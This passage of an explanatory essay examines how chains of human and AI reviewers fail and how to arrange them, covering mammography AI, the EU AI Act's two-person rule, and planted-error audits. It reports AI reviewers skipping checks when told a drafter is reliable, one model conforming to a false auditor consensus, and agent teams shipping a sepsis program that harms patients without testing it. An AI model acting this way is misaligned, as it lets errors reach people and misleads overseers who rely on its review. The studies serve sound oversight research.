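The AI worked from the image itself and was not given a radiologist's conclusion, whereas second readers in four of the five services could see the first decision. Its strengths also differed from the radiologists'. Among women attending their first screening, for whom radiologists had no earlier images to compare, the AI found at least as many cancers as the first reader while flagging fewer women (7.1 per cent, compared with 11.8 per cent).

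Even so, the AI's misses were far from independent of the first reader's. The AI found 54 per cent of all the cancers but, going by these figures, only about 27 per cent of those the first reader had missed. On Swain and Guttmann's scale, that is a dependence of about 49 per cent, which they call high. This is partly because the count includes cancers diagnosed up to 39 months later, many of which were probably not yet visible.

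This kind of software also can't check an image less carefully when someone else will look at it too, because it calculates a score from the image and has no information about who else will read it. A language model that reviews a draft may well have such information, because its instructions can describe the drafter, the other reviewers and what they decided.

### Do AI reviewers slacken too?

An AI reviewer can do less checking when it is told that the drafter is reliable. Lijo tested this with short financial briefs, each containing nine figures about three companies. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 40 drafts, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in each of 12 of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then reviewed the drafts with a tool for looking up the true figures one at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost.

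The reviewer caught every planted error when its instructions gave the true error rate of 30 per cent. When they gave a rate of 3 per cent instead, it checked about seven fewer of the nine figures on average, and in 29 of the 40 reviews it looked nothing up. It missed nine of the 12 errors, leaving a wrong figure in 22.5 per cent of briefs.

No other reviewer was involved, so this isn't social loafing. A full check took 27 minutes, while at the false rate of 3 per cent, an unchecked draft would lose an average of only 18 minutes (3 per cent of 600), so skipping the check appeared to take less time. The reviewer correctly followed instructions that were wrong.

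A warning hardly helped. Lijo added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, and 17.5 per cent of briefs still went out with an error. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this instruction, the AI noted that the 3 per cent figure was unverified and then checked nothing. But whenever a reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. The experiment used one reviewer model and planted errors, so other models may respond differently. Still, the results suggest that organisations should be careful about telling an AI reviewer that a draft comes from a trusted source.

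Shehata and Li (2026) looked more directly at the effect of other checkers in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*. They gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a puzzle that required linking three facts scattered through a log. The prompt always included a wrong answer as a preliminary guess. In some versions it also said that one or more named AI auditors, all fictitious, would evaluate the response and correct any errors.

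Mentioning one auditor barely changed accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and background text. The exception was GPT-5.4 with one background text, where accuracy fell from 98 to 25 per cent. Prompts that mentioned two or more auditors also included the claim that they had all agreed on the wrong answer. With these prompts, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from at least 98 per cent with no auditors to between 9 and 43 per cent, depending on the background text. Gemini's fell less, to a low of 59 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's did not fall.

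Most of what Shehata and Li call loafing seems better described as conformity. Accuracy usually fell when the prompt included a false consensus, but seldom when it only mentioned another checker. In one setting, GPT-5.4's written reasoning often cited the right evidence even though its final answer was wrong, which looks more like anchoring than a lack of effort.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that responsibility can diffuse among AI agents. The researchers asked AI agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95 per cent of cases and keep costs below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. In some runs one agent wrote the whole program, and in others a manager agent divided the work among eight coding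 agents, all using the same model.

The teams' programs generally caught fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's, but the gap varied widely among the five Claude models. It was about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's results on one task are therefore a poor guide to how a team of its agents will behave on another.

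In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, or to fix the problem when they noticed it. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for these three behaviours, the average gap between a single agent and a team shrank from 24 points to 4. The link between these behaviours and the gap was weaker in the news task. The agents had narrow assignments and mostly kept to them, so they resemble government offices that each approve their own paragraph of a document more than bystanders who hope somebody else will act.

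Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap. The researchers tried having a second agent approve each piece of code, having the coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable approach was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any part of it.

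### An AI that checks another AI's draft

The case for replacing a human reviewer with an AI is weaker when an AI also wrote the draft. A mammography AI and a radiologist learned to read images in different ways, but two language models have usually learned from much of the same text, so they may share false beliefs, as the three approvers at Citibank did.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. Better models make fewer errors, but when one checks another, it may be worse at catching the errors that remain. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model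 was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

Models from different companies also tend to err together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. Among human forecasters, the correlation is usually between 0.1 and 0.3.

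*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates correlations of 0.56 to 0.85 among AI models that debate a question, and 0.02 to 0.35 in human groups. A standard formula shows what this costs. If N reviewers have an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. Ten AI debaters are therefore worth between 1.2 and 1.7 independent ones, and ten people between 2.4 and 8.5. The study does not attribute this to loafing. The models could all be working at full effort and still repeat one another.

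These studies mostly compare models that answer the same question, rather than testing one model's check of another's draft. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reviewed research on AI-written code and found no study that directly measured the errors shared by an AI drafter and an AI reviewer, though one study it covers reported that a second agent accepted the first agent's mistakes. A reviewer that can look up the sources, as Lijo's could, should also depend less on what it learned in training.

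*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) is the closest test of whether adding a different model helps. It planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work and ran 900 AI reviews. When the model that had produced the work reviewed it in a fresh session and a different model also reviewed it, the pair caught 56.7 per cent of the errors, compared with 42.7 per cent for two fresh reviews by the original model. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the different model, so that model may simply have been the better reviewer.

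## How can a chain of reviewers be arranged so that each one still checks?

An organisation that wants to catch more errors can change what each reviewer looks for, whether they see earlier decisions, and whether anyone later finds out how well they checked, instead of adding another reviewer, human or machine. The evidence for these changes is mostly indirect, because researchers have usually tested one element at a time, such as the expectation of feedback, rather than a complete review procedure.

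### A blind second check on a sample

A second reviewer who doesn't know what the first one decided can't rely on that decision. In Dutch breast screening, this kind of blind reading caught more cancers than open reading, where the second reader sees the first one's result. Reviewing everything twice roughly doubles the work, so a less demanding option is to send a random tenth of the documents to a blind second reviewer.

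Rechecking one document in ten catches very few extra errors directly. Suppose 1,000 documents contain 100 errors and the first reviewer finds 70. A sample of 100 documents will contain about three of the 30 missed errors, and an equally good second reviewer will find about two of them. Any larger benefit has to come from the other 900 documents. If first reviewers can't tell which documents will be sampled, they have a reason to check them all, much like the people in the simulated chemical plant who expected individual feedback. But those people were certain they would get feedback, and a one-in-ten chance of a recheck may motivate reviewers less. The sample also has to stay secret until the first review is over, or reviewers could check the other documents less carefully.

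The sample can also be used to estimate how many errors the first reviewer catches, but the estimate is usually too high. Suppose a draft has ten errors. One reviewer finds six and a second finds five, four of which the first had also found. The organisation, which doesn't know the total, sees only that the first reviewer found four of the second's five errors. That suggests a detection rate of 80 per cent, when the true rate is 60. Three errors don't show up in the comparison at all because both reviewers missed them.

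### Planted errors and individual feedback

If an organisation plants the errors itself, it knows how many there are. Cymek describes a similar practice already used at airports, threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine inserts fake threats into its pictures of passengers' bags. The aim is to make threats more common, so that screeners miss fewer of them.

Planted errors also produce a score for each reviewer, but a score from a short test is imprecise. A reviewer who finds 14 out of 20 has an estimated detection rate of 70 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 85 per cent. With 70 out of 100, the range is still 60 to 78 per cent. If a manager ranks reviewers on a month of planted errors, their order will mostly be due to chance.

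The numbers are more useful for a whole department. If reviewers find 70 per cent of the planted errors and 21 real ones, the documents probably contained about 30 real errors, of which about nine remain. This assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones, which they often won't be, because it is much easier to change a digit than to invent a plausible misreading of a genuine source. Organisations could instead plant copies of errors they found too late in earlier documents.

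Planting errors can also offset the effect of shared blame. In Lijo's search model, two reviewers who split the blame find only 40 per cent of errors, while a sole reviewer finds 70 per cent. Suppose the organisation plants errors in as many additional drafts as contain real ones, and reviewers are blamed equally for missing either kind. Each reviewer then bears half the blame for twice as many errors, so the pair find 70 per cent again. This saves only about a minute and a half per draft on average, so planting is worthwhile only if making and removing the planted errors takes less time than that. The case for planting is stronger where a missed error wastes more than the ten hours assumed in that example.

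Planted errors can escape review. A false figure planted in a briefing can reach a minister, whereas a fake knife added to an X-ray image can't get onto a plane. If an organisation plants 200 errors a year, reviewers miss 60 of them, and the step that removes the leftovers fails once in 100 times, a planted error will go out roughly every 20 months. It is safer to plant errors only in a review copy and transfer the reviewers' corrections to a clean original. Payments need a hard block later in the process, so that a planted payment can't leave the bank even if the checker approves it.

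Feedback to individual reviewers depends on evidence of this kind, and should cover false alarms as well as detections. A poor score isn't always the reviewer's fault. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out that catching a machine's errors depends on how detectable they are as well as on the overseer's ability. If every checker misses the same planted error on the same screen, the organisation should redesign the screen.

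### Different errors for different reviewers

Planted errors and feedback give reviewers a reason to repeat a colleague's work properly. Another option is to give each reviewer a different task, so that nobody has to repeat the same check. One reviewer looks up the sources, another recalculates the figures, and a third tests the reasoning.

Giving each reviewer something different to check addresses one of the main causes of social loafing and ensures that somebody is assigned the tedious jobs. In *Lacey*, three lawyers handled the brief and each left the citations to somebody else. The evidence for dividing the checks comes from research on effort, not from trials with documents. For example, relay swimmers tried harder when their team couldn't do without them.

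Giving each reviewer a different check removes overlap. If the person who checks the sources is tired or careless, nobody else will look at them. Some errors also fall outside every reviewer's responsibility, like the smuggling paragraph that three government offices cleared without any of them treating it as theirs. If an AI draft leaves out an important risk, the reviewers who check its sources, figures and argument may all find nothing wrong.

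### Three people, one hour each and 60 pages

Suppose three people each have an hour to review a 60-page briefing that an AI system drafted. The briefing contains ten bad sources, ten wrong figures and ten errors in reasoning. The reviewers can all read everything at a minute per page, or they can each check for one kind of error.

The two plans do equally well in the search model, where only total reading time matters. Three people who each spend 20 minutes on the sources do as well as one who spends 60. Any difference must come from factors the model leaves out, and the detection rates assumed here reflect two of them. First, looking up a source takes a minute or two, so people reading a page a minute will hardly look up any. Second, errors in reasoning are visible on the page, and different readers may notice different ones.

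| Kind of error | One person reading everything finds | Three people reading everything find | One person checking only this kind finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | 10% | 27% | 60% |
| Figures | 30% | 66% | 70% |
| Reasoning | 50% | 88% | 70% |
| Errors found, out of 30 | 9 | 18 | 20, with one person on each kind |

The third column assumes that the readers miss errors independently. At these rates, readers who divide the work find two more errors overall, with about three more among the sources and about two fewer in the reasoning. This advantage is fragile, as the next table shows.

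| What changes | Errors found if everyone reads everything | Errors found if they divide the work |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 20 |
| Readers' misses are highly dependent | 14 | 20 |
| People loaf by a quarter, but only when reading everything | 15 | 20 |
| People loaf by a quarter under both plans | 15 | 15 |
| One of the three does nothing | 14.5 | 13 or 14 |
| Five of the 30 errors fit none of the three kinds | 18.3 | 16.7 |

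The table uses Swain and Guttmann's figure of 50 per cent for high dependence, which is close to the result for nurses in the 2026 trial. The loss of a quarter is what Cymek measured in pairs without individual feedback. The last row assumes that a general reader finds 30 per cent of the errors that fit no category and that the specialists find none.

Dividing the checks among reviewers is clearly better when they would otherwise relax or miss the same things. Having everyone read everything is better when one person may not do their part, when at least three of the 30 errors belong to none of the categories, or when an error in reasoning does more than about twice the damage of a bad source or a wrong figure. The two plans do equally well if a general reader can find 19 per cent of the bad sources instead of 10, which might well happen in a briefing with only a few citations.

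For a long AI draft with many sources, dividing the work looks like the better default, since the general readers together miss nearly three quarters of the bad sources. The person who tests the reasoning has to read all 60 pages anyway, so they are the natural choice to look for what is missing. Having someone else briefly check a few sources and figures blind would restore some of the overlap.

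### One person who answers for the whole

When reviewers divide the work, somebody has to notice what nobody has checked. An organisation can give this job to one person, who keeps track of who checked what, settles objections and can hold the document back. The role resembles the overseers Thompson proposed, and the arrangement that worked best for the teams of AI agents that wrote a sepsis program. At the two law firms in *Lacey*, such a person could have found the gap by asking who had looked up the 27 citations.

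A name on its own is not enough. Stephen Hadley had clear responsibility for Bush's speeches and still forgot the CIA's warnings.

Authors can also state what they are answering for. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) wrote *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* for an Australian government department ten months after Deloitte's corrected report came out. They disclose that they used AI tools to search and summarise literature and to edit their text, then declare that they "have verified the final content, including all factual claims and citations", and take full responsibility. Readers learn much more from this than from a signature. But five people make the declaration jointly, so readers can't tell who looked up which citation, and they have only the group's word that the checking was done, with no measure of how well.

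The main objection to a single owner is that the job can become a way of choosing in advance whom to blame. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm, creating an illusion of control. An owner therefore needs the authority to delay a document without asking permission, and enough time to use it. For the 60-page briefing, ten minutes might be enough to ask each reviewer what they covered, what they left out and what still worries them. The owner doesn't need to spend three hours repeating the review.

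Reviewers may also relax because the owner is the one blamed for mistakes. To avoid this, each reviewer has to stay answerable for their own part, and the owner for how the parts fit together.

### Layers that find nothing

Removing a reviewer saves time and leaves the others with one fewer person to rely on. It does not have to reduce safety, as the American intensive care unit found when it dropped mandatory double checks.

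The test for a review layer is how many errors it finds that earlier layers missed. Suppose a review takes six minutes and an escaped error causes 600 minutes of extra work. The layer saves as much time as it takes if it catches an average of one extra error per 100 documents. Finding nothing in 50 documents is weak evidence against the layer, because a layer with that catch rate would still have a 61 per cent chance of finding nothing. That chance falls to 5 per cent after about 300 documents.

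When errors are rare and disastrous, even a long record of what a check has caught can be a misleading guide to its value. The crew at Barksdale who finally looked through the missile windows had presumably confirmed many harmless loads before that one. A manager who judged their check by its past finds might have abolished the only check that worked. Planting errors is a fairer test because it shows whether a check catches errors when they are present.

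A layer may also be useful without finding anything, if it deters fraud or makes first reviewers more careful. An organisation that isn't sure whether a layer helps could drop it for a random half of its documents and compare how many errors are later found in each half.

### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of all the systems it classes as high-risk, but it sets a minimum number of people only for remote biometric identification. Under Article 14(5), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, nobody may act on a match from one of these systems until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

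The European Commission's *Recital 17* page defines these systems as ones that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. According to the examples on the Commission's *Biometrics* page, the rule covers a system that takes faces from a stadium's cameras after an incident and searches a database for the offenders. It doesn't cover face recognition at the stadium gate, where visitors step up to the camera, or software that unlocks a phone.

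In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the two-person requirement does not apply where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are also areas where a false match can do the most harm, as it did to Brandon Mayfield.

Because both people must confirm a match, either can block it. The rule therefore protects people whom the system has wrongly identified, but it also loses some correct identifications.

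How much protection it gives depends on what "separately" means. The Act's recitals explain its purpose, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, the two people may work for the same organisation or different ones, and one of them may be the person operating the system. It may be enough for the system to record the two verifications automatically in its logs. A colleague who only countersigns has presumably not verified anything separately. But neither the article nor the recital requires blind review, so the second person may apparently know what the first decided. Both people also start from the match that the machine proposed, just as all the FBI's reviewers started from Mayfield.

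The logs won't show whether both people looked carefully. The European Commission's *Article 12* page lists the minimum contents, which include when each use of the system began and ended, the database it searched, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. They don't include what each person compared or how long they took. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to test oversight, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure how well it works. A log with two names would satisfy a checklist, while planting false matches would be closer to an experiment.

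The Act requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this duty shouldn't fall on providers, or at least not on them alone. The bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system and chooses the overseers, and its causes include motivation and working conditions that a provider doesn't control. The Act names no other psychological bias, so it doesn't mention that two verifiers may rely on each other.

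Article 14(5) does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the group that includes biometric systems, without changing the wording of Article 14(5). Systems already on the market by that date will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, and new units of an unchanged model get the same exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A private company that installs an older model and never significantly alters it may never need a second reviewer.
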